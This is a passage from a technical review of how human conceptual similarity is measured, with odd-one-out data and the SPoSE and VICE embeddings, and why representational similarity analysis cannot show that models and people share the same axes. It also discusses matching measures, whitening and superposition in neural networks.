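| Explanatory theories | Readings and effects that follow causal knowledge | Surface resemblance alone predicts the readings, and steering leaves related inferences unchanged |
| Concepts as vectors | No particular axis; operations on vectors carry the meaning | No feasible operation recovers a relation that people know |

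## How human conceptual structure is measured

Researchers need data from people to test any of these predictions, and every method of collecting it leaves something out. In some studies people judge how similar two things are, in some they describe what a thing is like, and in others they only choose between options.

### Ratings, lists and triplets

The simplest method is to ask people to rate how similar or related two words are. Raters for SimLex-999, a set of 999 English word pairs, scored similarity in meaning and were told to ignore mere association, so "coast" and "shore" score high but "clothes" and "closet" score low. MEN, a set of 3,000 pairs, measures relatedness instead, so a pair like "clothes" and "closet" should score high. A model could therefore match people on one set and not on the other. Neither set records why a pair got its score. A high rating for "wolf" and "shark"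 could reflect that both are dangerous, that both are animals or that both hunt.

In feature listing, researchers ask people directly what properties an object has. In an influential study by Ken McRae and colleagues, hundreds of people named properties of 541 objects, such as "is a tool" and "heavy" for a hammer, and produced 2,526 features. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, point out several weaknesses of this method. Features are treated as present or absent, not as a matter of degree. People list some extremely specific features but leave out many that most objects share. They also rarely think of properties that matter only in unusual situations, such as that a tomato can be thrown. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, add that someone may say that an animal lives in Florida but forget to say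 that it is an animal.

A second round of checking can recover some of the features that people leave out. In a Belgian study, 1,003 Dutch speakers listed features, and four raters then judged whether each feature was true of each concept. If someone listed "dangerous" for a shark, the raters also considered it for a ladder. But they never considered a property that nobody had listed for any concept. Researchers can instead choose the dimensions themselves and have people rate every word on each one, as Jeffrey Binder and colleagues did with 65 dimensions, but then they cannot discover a dimension they didn't think of.

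In an anchored triplet task, people choose which of two options is closer to a third item, the anchor. Linhardt and colleagues used this task with "cat", "rat" and "meow". Because people compare items instead of rating their similarity on a scale, they don't have to agree on what a 5 out of 7 means. The odd-one-out task also avoids ratings, but it has no anchor. People pick the item least like the other two, which amounts to picking the most similar pair.

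### The THINGS data

The largest collection of odd-one-out choices uses THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 objects chosen to represent those that American English has names for. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) report 4.70 million choices by 12,340 people in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. They recruited these people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each choice, a person saw three photographs and clicked on the odd one out. The researchers told people to focus on the object, but not what should count as similar. Workers earned ten cents for 20 choices and typically took under three seconds for each. The researchers discarded about 15% of the original choices because the workers had been too fast, too repetitive or inconsistent about their own age.

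The third object gives a context for comparing the other two. Zheng and colleagues expect people to pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks. Showing each object in many random triplets averages over such contexts. The data cover less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets of the 1,854 objects, but every pair of objects appears at least once, and about eight times on average.

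The odd-one-out task can miss properties that rarely decide a choice. For example, danger matters a great deal to someone facing a wolf, but it will barely show up in the data if it decides few choices among photographs of wolves, teapots and sofas. People making quick decisions about photographs probably also rely more on properties they can see. Photographs only work for concrete things, although Muttenthaler and colleagues also analysed about 800,000 odd-one-out choices among 2,372 adjectives.

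### From choices to dimensions

Zheng and colleagues turn the choices into dimensions with a method called sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE). It gives each object i a vector x_i whose entries are zero or positive. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their vectors, S_ij = Σ_f x_if x_jf, where f runs over the dimensions. Given the triplet i, j, k, the probability that a person picks i and j as the most similar pair is

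P(i, j) = e^(S_ij) / (e^(S_ij) + e^(S_ik) + e^(S_jk))

Suppose the triplet is a beetle, a bison and an abacus, and that there are only three dimensions, "animal", "wooden" and "small". Let the beetle be (1.2, 0, 0.8), the bison (1.5, 0, 0) and the abacus (0, 1, 0.5). These numbers are invented, but the calculation is the real one:

| Pair | Similarity | e^similarity | Probability | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
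| Beetle and bison | 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 | 6.05 | 71% | Abacus |
| Beetle and abacus | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 1.49 | 17% | Bison |
| Bison and abacus | 0 | 1.00 | 12% | Beetle |

In reality, nobody knows the vectors in advance. The algorithm starts from random values and adjusts them to minimise

−Σ log P(chosen pair) + λ Σ x_if

where the first sum runs over all the choices in the training data and the second over all the entries of all the vectors. If a person picks the abacus, the first term rewards a higher "animal" value for the bison. Raising it from 1.5 to 2 would increase the probability of that choice from 71% to 82%. The second term, the penalty, puts a price of λ on every unit added, so a value stays above zero only if it improves the predictions enough. Zheng and colleagues tried a range of values for λ and kept the one that best predicted choices they had set aside.

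The penalty also reduces the number of dimensions. If two dimensions have the same value x for one object and the same value y for another, they add 2xy to the similarity of the two objects. A single dimension with the values √2x and √2y adds just as much but incurs only 71% of the penalty, so SPoSE merges dimensions that are nearly alike. Using the first 1.45 million choices, Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and kept 49, after many had shrunk to almost zero. Half of the objects had non-zero values on 14 dimensions or fewer. With the full data, Hebart and colleagues obtained 66 dimensions, partly because some old ones had split, such as a mixture of "plant-related" and "green". They had predicted a number close to this from the smaller data set, and they expect little further growth.

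*VICE* replaces two of SPoSE's arbitrary choices. The penalty in SPoSE is equivalent to assuming in advance that the values follow an exponential distribution, but Muttenthaler and colleagues saw that the values on the two most important dimensions did not look like that. There was a tall spike at zero and a broad spread of larger values. They therefore assumed a mixture of two normal distributions centred on zero, one narrow and one wide:

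p(x) = π N(0, σ²_spike) + (1 − π) N(0, σ²_slab)

where π is the probability that a value comes from the narrow one. This lets most values shrink towards zero without also shrinking the large ones much.

For each object and dimension, *VICE* estimates a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single number, and sets any negative value to zero. Muttenthaler and colleagues use the standard deviations to choose which dimensions to keep. They drop a dimension if five or fewer objects have a value above zero with at least 95% probability, after correcting for testing many objects. Training stops once the number of remaining dimensions has stayed the same for, say, 500 passes through the data. On 1.5 million THINGS choices, *VICE* kept 44 dimensions on average and SPoSE kept 52, and they predicted new choices about equally well (63.8% and 63.7% correct).

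### Whether the dimensions belong to people

Many of the dimensions look meaningful. The objects with the highest values are animals on one dimension and red things on another. In *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements*, Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested whether other people see the same meanings. Riesenhuber (2020), in the commentary *How the mind sees the world*, reports that participants labelled most of the 49 dimensions easily and very consistently, with names such as "food-related" and "red". Other participants rated objects along the dimensions after seeing example images with high and low values but no verbal labels. Their ratings predicted how similar people would find pairs of those objects.

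Feature lists also support the labels. Zheng and colleagues predicted each of the 49 dimensions from 5,929 features that people had listed in a separate study, and the median correlation between the predicted and actual values was 0.58. For instance, the feature "is red" helped predict a dimension on which red objects had the highest values.

None of this shows that people organise objects along these axes. SPoSE predicts choices from dot products alone, and these, like cosines, stay the same when the axes rotate. If the "animal" and "small" axes in the example turn by 45 degrees, the beetle's values on them change from (1.2, 0.8) to (1.41, −0.28) and the bison's from (1.5, 0) to (1.06, −1.06). Their similarity is still 1.8, and every probability in the table stays the same, so people's choices do not rule out the rotated axes. SPoSE rejects them only because they contain negative numbers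 and because the absolute values of the three objects on these two axes now add up to 4.5 instead of 4.0. Zheng and colleagues required non-negative values so that each value could be read as the degree to which something is present. That is reasonable for an analyst who wants readable axes, but because the requirement was chosen to make the axes readable, their readability is weak evidence that people use them.

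The constraints can be defended as psychologically plausible. Most properties don't apply to most objects, and two objects hardly become more alike because neither is a vegetable. If people's dimensions are sparse and non-negative, a method that assumes this should find them. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on simulated data with known dimensions. Given a table of similarities S, the method looks for a non-negative matrix W such that S ≈ WWᵀ. It recovered the dimensions accurately when each item belonged to only a few of them, and less accurately as they became more diffuse and overlapping. The simulations therefore support this defence only if human dimensions are sparse, which is part of what researchers want to find out.

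Stability is weaker evidence than it seems, because each run applies the same constraints. The dimensions also aren't fully stable. When Zheng and colleagues ran SPoSE another 11 times on the same data, it returned 47 to 50 dimensions, and two runs shared on average only about 39 dimensions that correlated at 0.8 or more. Mahner and colleagues note that different starting points can lead to different but similarly good solutions, although the dimensions they found in real data were mostly stable. They also warn that a model with too many dimensions can fit noise with dimensions that still look semantically coherent. People might well agree on a name for a dimension that only fits noise.

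Changing the method can change the dimensions much more than it changes the predictions. Muttenthaler and colleagues applied *VICE* and SPoSE to choices among 36 foods. *VICE* used 5 dimensions on average and SPoSE used 16, but their typical accuracies were 69.3% and 69.8%. In *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials*, the five best *VICE* models of people's judgements of wood had between five and nine dimensions, depending on the settings. The similarities from the best model correlated at 0.92 on average with those from the other four. The paper takes this as a sign that the dimensions kept their meaning, but the correlation can't show that, because rotating the axes would change the dimensions and still give a correlation of 1.

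The human axes may therefore be a convenient basis, like those of a sparse autoencoder. If SPoSE and a sparse autoencoder both return a "food" direction, some of the agreement may arise because both methods are biased toward sparse, readable axes. A useful control would be to have people name and rate rotated axes that predict the choices equally well. Another would be to use Garner's sorting tests to check whether "animal" and "small" are separable.

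### Noise ceilings

People often disagree about which object in a triplet is the odd one out, so no model can predict every choice. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach. To estimate it, researchers show the same triplets to many people. A model that has to give one answer per triplet does best by always giving the most popular one, so the ceiling is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, averaged over triplets. If 60% pick the abacus, 30% the bison and 10% the beetle, that triplet contributes 60% to the average.

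Hebart, Contier and colleagues estimated the ceiling on three sets of repeated triplets and got 68.91%, 68.74% and 67.67%. These figures are higher than the chance that two people agree. If the answers to a triplet split 60%, 30% and 10%, the ceiling for that triplet is 60%, but two randomly chosen people give the same answer only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). The 66-dimensional embedding predicted 64.13% of choices. Guessing gives 33.3%, so the embedding is 87–90% of the way from guessing to the ceiling, depending on the ceiling estimate.

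The estimate is probably a little too high, because the most popular answer in a small sample is popular partly by chance. If 25 people chose at random, the most popular answer would get about 43% of the votes on average, but no model could predict a new person's choice more than a third of the time.

A ceiling also applies only to the score for which researchers computed it. Zheng and colleagues collected choices for every possible triplet of 48 objects and predicted them with an embedding trained on data in which no two of those objects appeared together. It predicted 59.2% of the individual choices correctly. Its predictions of how often people paired each two objects across all triplets correlated at 0.90 with the actual frequencies, because averaging cancels much of the disagreement among choices. The same embedding, or a language model compared with these data, can therefore look mediocre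 or excellent depending on the score.

### Similar in what respect

In 1972, the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar is almost uninformative until one specifies in what respect. At an airport, for example, an onlooker may compare suitcases by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination. Which suitcases are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. If Goodman is right, a table of similarities between objects doesn't describe a fixed structure in people's heads.

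The odd-one-out task partly answers this because the third object suggests the respect in which to compare the other two. A single set of vectors can therefore produce different choices in different contexts. In the invented example, people pair the beetle with the bison 71% of the time when the third object is an abacus. If a wasp at (1.2, 0, 0.9) replaces the abacus, the same vectors predict that people will pair the beetle with the bison only 29% of the time, because the wasp matches the beetle even better than the bison does.

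In SPoSE, however, context cannot change how much each dimension counts. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a tomato shown with a lipstick and a rock. People could pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown. SPoSE gives redness the same weight whether someone is cooking or looking for something to throw. In Tversky's experiment with Austria, people went from favouring Sweden to favouring Hungary as the most similar country when Norway replaced Poland as the third option. SPoSE's choice rule could not produce this reversal, because the odds of Sweden against Hungary would depend only on each country's similarity to Austria.

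The average over contexts also depends on which objects the researchers included. If THINGS had contained 300 more weapons, people would have seen more triplets in which all three objects were dangerous, so they couldn't use danger to pick the odd one out, and more in which two weapons appeared with a harmless object. The resulting dimensions might well have been different.

Researchers can also tell people in which respect to compare objects, as Goodman demanded. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* collected triplet judgments of the same 190 THINGS objects from three separate groups. One group compared the objects by perceptual properties, one by conceptual properties and one by the contexts in which the objects occur. Such instructions make the answers easier to interpret, but this study now has three structures for the same objects,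 and a model's geometry could match any of them. The instructions also limit what researchers can discover, because if they ask people to compare objects by danger, they cannot conclude from the answers that people would use danger without being told to.

### Whose structure

SPoSE and VICE fit one set of vectors to everyone's choices. Zheng and colleagues explicitly don't distinguish between a person who answers inconsistently and two people who consistently disagree. Hebart, Contier and colleagues showed some people the same triplet twice, which makes it possible to separate the two. They estimate that a model tailored to each person could predict at most 86.34% of choices, compared with about 68% for a model that gives everyone the same answer. Some of that gap may come from memory, since the repeats were only 16 to 20 triplets apart. The rest would reflect stable differences between people,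 which a model fitted to everyone's choices together treats as noise.

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, studied such differences directly. They asked 1,799 people in the US questions such as whether a chicken or a whale is more similar to a penguin. Half of the participants compared ten animals and half compared ten politicians. Everyone answered 36 questions twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time. Marti and colleagues report that agreement between people averaged 50%, which they take to mean that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. This number is hard to interpret, because if a share p of people choose one of two options, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50%. The reported agreement for single concepts goes as low as 33%, so it can't be a simple average over pairs of people.

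Their main analysis avoids the problem. It sorts people into groups with similar answers, and forms a new group only if the differences are too large for people's own inconsistency to explain. This produced 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Two random people had a 14% to 70% chance of belonging to the same group for an animal, and a 13% to 33% chance for a politician. Participants typically guessed that about two-thirds of people would agree with them, even when hardly anyone did.

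Marti and colleagues describe the groups as having different concepts, but Goodman's argument suggests another explanation. Someone who pairs the penguin with the whale may be thinking of swimming, and someone who pairs it with the chicken may be thinking of biology, though both know the same facts about penguins. A second experiment makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Marti and colleagues asked 1,000 people yes-or-no questions about 105 features, such as whether a finch is smart, and found similar numbers of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people were divided on whether they are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge, however, that people may have disagreed about the meaning of "graceful" rather than about seals.

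Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, found that human conceptual structure was largely consistent across measures. They compared three sources of data on the same 30 tools and reptiles or amphibians: the Belgian feature lists, anchored triplets from 18 Americans, and ratings of all 435 pairs by ten Americans. For each pair of sources, they measured how much of the variation in one set of distances the other explained. The Belgian features and the American triplets matched best, at 96%, followed by the features and the pair ratings, at 84%. The two American sources matched least, at 72%. In this small comparison, the choice of task seems to have mattered more than language or nationality.

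The two studies are compatible. Suresh and colleagues averaged over people, which hides individual differences, and their items came from two very different categories, tools and reptiles. Anyone who separates the two will get most of the large distances right. Marti and colleagues looked at individuals, and all their animals were birds, sea mammals or fish, so participants had to make much finer distinctions. People may agree on broad categories but differ on the distinctions within them. Belgium and the US are not very different culturally, so agreement between their people is weak evidence for a universal structure.

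If people differ, the human structure in the THINGS data summarizes how a population's choices are distributed and may not describe any one person. Suppose half of all people always pair the tomato with the lipstick and the other half always pair it with the rock. A model fitted to everyone's choices would give the tomato moderate values for both redness and throwability and predict each choice half of the time, although each person is consistent. There is also too little data to fit a separate embedding for each person. Participants made about 380 choices on average, while an embedding of 1,854 objects in 66 dimensions has more than 122,000 values. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that their participants were Americans on Mechanical Turk, and that a chef might classify foods differently from a layperson.

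A comparison with a model should specify whose concepts the model should match and measure how well people match one another. If two people's rankings of objects by danger typically correlate at 0.6, a model direction that correlates at 0.6 with each person's ranking matches people as well as they match each other. The same direction might correlate much more strongly with the average ranking, because averaging removes individual differences.

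## Why matching similarities does not identify matching axes

To compare a model with people, researchers have to relate a few dozen human dimensions to thousands of unlabelled coordinates. The usual solution is to compare similarities instead of dimensions. Philosophers were already arguing in the 1990s about whether this works.

### Churchland's semantic space

Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a region in a space with many dimensions, and that concepts have similar meanings if they lie close together. In one of his examples, face perception, each dimension stands for a property that affects how similar two faces look, such as the width of the nose. Churchland drew three dimensions but thought people probably use at least twenty.

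Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, objected that similarity in a space depends on the choice of dimensions. If a space of faces uses the owner's weight instead of the width of the nose, faces that lie close together no longer look alike. They also argued that the space can't explain what its dimensions mean. If "wolf" gets its meaning partly from its position on a "dangerous" dimension, "dangerous" must get its meaning in some other way, perhaps from a causal link to dangerous things. But then "wolf" could get its meaning from a causal link to wolves, and the space would be unnecessary. Finally, people may not share the same dimensions. Someone who thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara has a dimension that someone who has never heard of Guadalajara lacks, so we can't use distances within each person's space to determine how similar their concepts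 of Nebraska are.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, offered a way around the last problem. They measured the distances between a network's internal states for different inputs, did the same for a second network, and compared the two sets. The networks can differ in size because each gives one distance for each pair of inputs. Networks trained on the same categorisation task reached similar internal states, even when their inputs were coded differently. Churchland considered this a decisive answer to the problem.

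Fodor and Lepore replied that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. The dimensions of a semantic space are properties, such as the width of a nose, but the dimensions in Laakso and Cottrell's networks are the activities of units. Similar arrangements of neural states don't establish similar contents without a further argument. This seems right, although Laakso and Cottrell showed how to compare two systems without first matching their dimensions. Their method works because it doesn't use the dimensions, so it can't show whether the two systems share them.

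### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists later developed the same idea into representational similarity analysis (RSA), now a standard tool for comparing models with brains and with people. It has four steps:

1. Present the same n items to both systems and record each system's response to each item.
2. Within each system, compute the similarity or distance between the responses to every pair of items.
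3. List each pair once, which gives n(n − 1)/2 numbers per system. For the 1,854 THINGS objects, that is 1,717,731 numbers.
4. Correlate the two lists.

For people, the similarities can come straight from judgments, so the researcher doesn't need to know anything about the dimensions behind them.

To see why RSA can't identify axes, write the responses as a matrix X with one row per item and one column per unit. The matrix XXᵀ then contains the dot products of all pairs of items. Rotating the axes multiplies X by a matrix Q for which QQᵀ is the identity matrix, so

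(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

The dot products stay the same. So do the lengths, since an item's length is the square root of its dot product with itself. Cosines and straight-line distances are calculated from dot products and lengths, so they stay the same too.

Suppose a system describes three objects by how much they are animals and how much they are tools. A carthorse is both. Turning the points by 45 degrees gives new coordinates:

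| Object | Animal | Tool | First turned axis | Second turned axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Hammer | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Carthorse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

In both versions, the dot product is 0 for wolf and hammer, 1 for wolf and carthorse, and 1 for hammer and carthorse. RSA therefore gives a perfect score of 1, even though the axes differ. The first turned axis contrasts animals with tools, and the second adds the two properties together.

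Conversely, if two sets of points in the same number of dimensions have identical dot products, one is a rotation or reflection of the other. A complete table of dot products therefore determines everything about the points except the axes. For the 66-dimensional THINGS embedding, this leaves 2,145 independent rotation angles undetermined. Linear readouts can't identify the axes either, because if the dot product of w and x gives an object's danger, the dot product of the rotated vectors Qᵀw and Qᵀx gives the same value.

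One common version of RSA is a partial exception, because rotation can change its score somewhat. It measures the similarity of two items by correlating their responses across units, which involves first subtracting each item's average response. This removes the direction along which all units change equally, and that direction depends on the axes. The change in score comes from that one direction and does not show which axes are meaningful.

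Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that some researchers want scores to stay the same under any invertible linear map, not just rotation, because a later layer could undo the map. Such a measure can become useless when there are more units than items. With 3,072 units and 360 words, it would normally rate any two models as identical. Klabunde and colleagues also note that treating rotated representations as equivalent makes no sense when the axes already have meanings, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright". This objection applies to the axis claim about human concepts, which is also about axes with meanings.

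### What can single out axes

A rule against negative values, like the one in SPoSE, excludes the turned version of the example, because the hammer has −0.71 on the first axis. The rule allows no change except swapping the two axes, but only because the wolf is purely an animal and the hammer purely a tool. If the objects were at (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (1, 1), one could turn them by up to 26 degrees in either direction without making any value negative. The rule determines the axes only if the collection contains objects close to each pure type.

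Which axes are sparser also depends on which objects are in the collection. The absolute values in the table add up to 4 for the original axes and 4.24 for the turned ones, so a penalty on the total favours the original. If we add a sheepdog, which is also both an animal and a tool, at (1, 1), the totals become 6 and 5.66. Without the rule against negative values, the penalty now favours the turned axes, even though the concepts are the same. This is a reason to check whether sparse dimensions reappear when the items change, as well as when the algorithm is run again.

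Analysts impose non-negativity and sparsity, but a network can also have special axes because of how it computes. Many layers apply a function to each unit separately, such as a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A ReLU leaves the original wolf, hammer and carthorse unchanged but moves the turned hammer from (−0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71). Its dot product with the turned wolf rises from 0 to 0.5, so rotating the axes before a ReLU changes what the network computes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such axes a privileged basis and notes that there is pressure for features to align with them, but they often don't.

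*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested the effect of these functions by training networks with new ones that favour directions other than the usual unit axes. The activations clustered only around the new directions. This is good evidence that the function can determine where a network's axes lie, so privileged axes need not reflect anything in the data, let alone in human thought. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives more weight to the task, arguing that privileged axes emerge from the constraints of solving a hard one. This could explain why separately trained networks share them. People would share them only if their minds faced similar constraints.

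Researchers can also test how later processing uses the information. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) argue that calling brain activity a representation implies that other neurons use it in a way that contributes to behaviour, which researchers can test by manipulating the activity. In the example, suppose that moving a state along the "animal" axis changes a model's answers about feeding and breathing but not about handles, and that moving it along the "tool" axis does the reverse. Movement along a turned axis would change both sets of answers. That would favour the original axes, whatever coordinates the network is stored in. Researchers can't steer a person's thoughts in this way, and the closest human equivalents are probably Garner's sorting tests.

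### Matching units one by one

To compare axes directly, one needs a measure that changes when they rotate but not when someone merely renumbers the units. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, start with networks of equal size. They compare two distances:

- min over rotations and reflections Q of |X − YQ|
- min over reorderings P of |X − YP|

The Procrustes distance between the original and turned versions of the example is zero. The one-to-one matching distance is zero only if each unit in one network has an identical counterpart in the other.

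Its counterpart for correlations pairs the units so that the average correlation between partners is as high as possible, and uses that average as the score. In the example, the best pairing of the original axes with the turned ones has correlations of 0.87 and 0.50, so the score is 0.68. If the points turn by only 22.5 degrees, the score is 0.93. RSA with dot products would give 1 in both cases.

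Networks usually differ in size, so Khosla and Williams allow a unit to divide its match among several partners. The soft matching score is

s(X, Y) = max Σ P_ij corr(x_i, y_j)

where x_i and y_j are the responses of single units to all the items, and P_ij is the weight of each match. Each unit in a network of N_x units has a total weight of 1/N_x, and each unit in the other network has 1/N_y. No unit can be left out or counted more than its share.

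A simpler method matches every unit to its best partner and lets several units share one. In an example from Khosla and Williams, networks X and Y each have three units, X's units are uncorrelated with Y's, and network Z contains all six. The simpler method matches both X and Y perfectly to Z, although X and Y have nothing in common. Soft matching gives each of them a score of 0.5 with Z. Misleading matches would be a much worse problem for a sparse autoencoder with tens of thousands of latents, where almost any human dimension might appear to match some latent well.

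But soft matching isn't ideal for that comparison either. With 66 human dimensions and 16,384 latents, each dimension would have to receive the weight of about 248 latents, so the score could be low even if every human dimension had one perfect partner. A fairer test would choose the partners on some items, score them on others, and repeat this with rotated axes. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) use a test of this kind on language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They also distinguish two ways an axis can be special: it may recur in independently trained systems or align with an interpretable property, and it could do either without the other.

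Khosla and Williams used soft matching to test two hypotheses about networks trained separately. On the arbitrary-basis hypothesis, the networks may arrive at similar arrangements of points, but their axes have no consistent relation. On the convergent-basis hypothesis, individual units also end up with similar responses. To decide between them, Khosla and Williams chose a random rotation Q and applied it to one network by degrees, using

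Q^α = exp(α log Q)

where α = 0 leaves the axes alone and α = 1 applies the full rotation. If the axes were arbitrary, the soft matching score with the other network should stay about the same on average. If they converge, it should fall.

It fell steadily in both early and late layers of image classifiers. This happened for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, for two architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16), and for networks trained on different image sets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The axes were similar but not identical. This is strong evidence against fully arbitrary axes in these networks, and RSA could not have provided it. It doesn't show that the shared axes are human concepts, and Khosla and Williams say that most hidden units don't seem to be semantically meaningful.

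### Sparse component alignment

Even in a system with special axes, a concept may involve a group of units instead of one. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) developed a measure called sparse component alignment for this case in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*. It starts with a matrix D of responses, whose rows are images and whose columns are units or voxels (small volumes of brain tissue). An algorithm then finds two matrices, R and W, that have no negative entries and satisfy D ≈ RW. R contains the response of each of 20 components to each image, and W contains the weight of each component in each unit or voxel.

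For every pair of images, the method calculates the share of 50 runs in which both images produce their strongest response in the same component. The final score is the correlation between the two systems' shares. As in RSA, this is still a comparison of pairs of images, but the numbers now depend on the components and therefore on the axes.

Marvi and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data built from sparse components. When they rotated the data by larger angles, or in more planes at once, its alignment with the unrotated data dropped further, but the RSA similarity between the two stayed high. So the alignment measure is sensitive to axes, at least if the underlying components are sparse.

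They then analysed the brain activity of four people looking at photographs, in three pathways of the visual system. The ventral stream is involved in recognising objects, the lateral stream in perceiving motion and social interaction, and the dorsal stream in guiding action. The ventral components responded to scenes, faces, bodies, food and text. The correlations between these responses and people's ratings of how salient the category was in each image ranged from 0.44 for text to 0.80 for faces. For AlexNet, a network trained to classify images, the three main measures gave these scores:

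| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction of voxels | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| RSA | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| Sparse component alignment | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

Under linear prediction, an object classifier scores no higher as a model of the ventral stream than of the other streams. Its score for the ventral stream is moderately higher under RSA, and more than three times as high under sparse component alignment. Marvi and colleagues conclude that such networks share axes with the ventral stream in particular.

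The conclusion fits what neuroscientists expect, which is some reason to trust the measure but could also lead them to accept it too easily. The paper's own check weakens the conclusion, because matching the same components one to one between networks and brains gave only modest similarity in all three streams. The large difference therefore depends on the step that converts components into pairs of images. The results of that step show that the network and the ventral stream group images in similar ways, which isn't quite the same as having the same axes.

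### The choice of inner product

Rotation leaves cosines unchanged, but uneven stretching can change them. In the example, the carthorse has a cosine of 0.71 with both the wolf and the hammer. Stretching the "tool" axis by a factor of three moves the hammer to (0, 3) and the carthorse to (1, 3), so the carthorse's cosine becomes 0.32 with the wolf and 0.95 with the hammer. If the next layer divides the "tool" coordinate by three, the network's output is the same as before, yet an RSA based on cosines gives a score of only 0.76 between the two versions.

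Transformers allow this kind of change in one place, the attention heads. An attention head computes how much one token draws on another by multiplying a "query" vector by a "key" vector. Yao and colleagues note that in ordinary attention, transforming all the queries by any invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves the product unchanged. The angles among keys, or among queries, can therefore change without changing what the model computes. The transformation doesn't affect the residual stream, so this particular objection doesn't apply to angles measured there.

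A language model's output raises a similar problem. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the probability of the next token y after a text x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the model's vector for the text and γ(y) is its vector for the token. For any invertible matrix A, replacing γ with Aγ and λ with the inverse transpose of A times λ leaves every probability unchanged. The model's predictions don't determine the angle between two token vectors, so researchers have to choose an inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles.

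Kiho Park and colleagues chose one that should put concepts at right angles if they can vary independently, as a word's language and its grammatical gender might. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes how to compute it. One takes the covariance matrix Σ of the token vectors over the whole vocabulary and replaces each vector γ with Σ^(−1/2)γ. This is called whitening, because it makes the variance equal in all directions. The inner product of two token vectors then becomes

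⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀΣ⁻¹γ′

This solves the stretching problem. If A transforms all the vectors, the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ, and

(Aγ)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Aγ′) = γᵀΣ⁻¹γ′

so the result doesn't depend on A. In exchange, it depends on the vocabulary. A model with thousands of extra tokens for computer code would have a different Σ, and possibly a different angle between "dangerous" and "fast".

Perpendicular directions after whitening are also weak evidence that a model has learned to separate two concepts. Yao and colleagues cite an argument by Satvik Golechha and colleagues that whitening can itself make directions perpendicular. Whether whitening improves agreement with human ratings must be tested separately, with human data. Whitening can't determine the choice of axes, because rotating the whitened space leaves the variance equal in all directions.

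### When the same features get a low score

Superposition can make two systems look different even if they represent the same things. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, consider a network that packs n features, listed in a vector z, into m units, where m is smaller than n. Its activity is y = Az, and the dot product of two items is

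y_i·y_j = z_iᵀAᵀA z_j = z_iᵀG z_j

where G = AᵀA records how much the directions of the features overlap. For uncorrelated features with equal variance, and many items, the RSA score between networks a and b approaches

Tr(G_a G_b) / √(Tr(G_a²) Tr(G_b²))

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score depends only on how the networks pack the features. If each network packs them at random and independently, it is roughly m/n when m is much smaller than n. Two networks that store the same 1,000 features in 100 units would score about 0.09.

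Under this formula, a model can have the same features as people and still get a low similarity score. Suppose human similarity judgments gave equal weight to 1,000 separate features, so that G is the identity matrix. A model with exactly the same features, packed at random into 100 units, would score only about 0.30. Real networks probably don't pack features at random, and two networks with similar training may pack them in similar ways, so these figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that pairs of networks sharing only some features could score higher than pairs sharing all their features, if the pairs sharing all of them compressed them more. A ranking of models by RSA may therefore partly reflect how much they compress their features.

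Measures that match units have the same weakness. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, analyze a case in which each unit of one network represents a single feature and each unit of the other mixes n features equally. The best-matched units then have a correlation of 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features. They also trained pairs of small networks to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units. The two networks in a pair often represented the same features but mixed them differently, and almost no unit had a partner with a correlation above 0.5.

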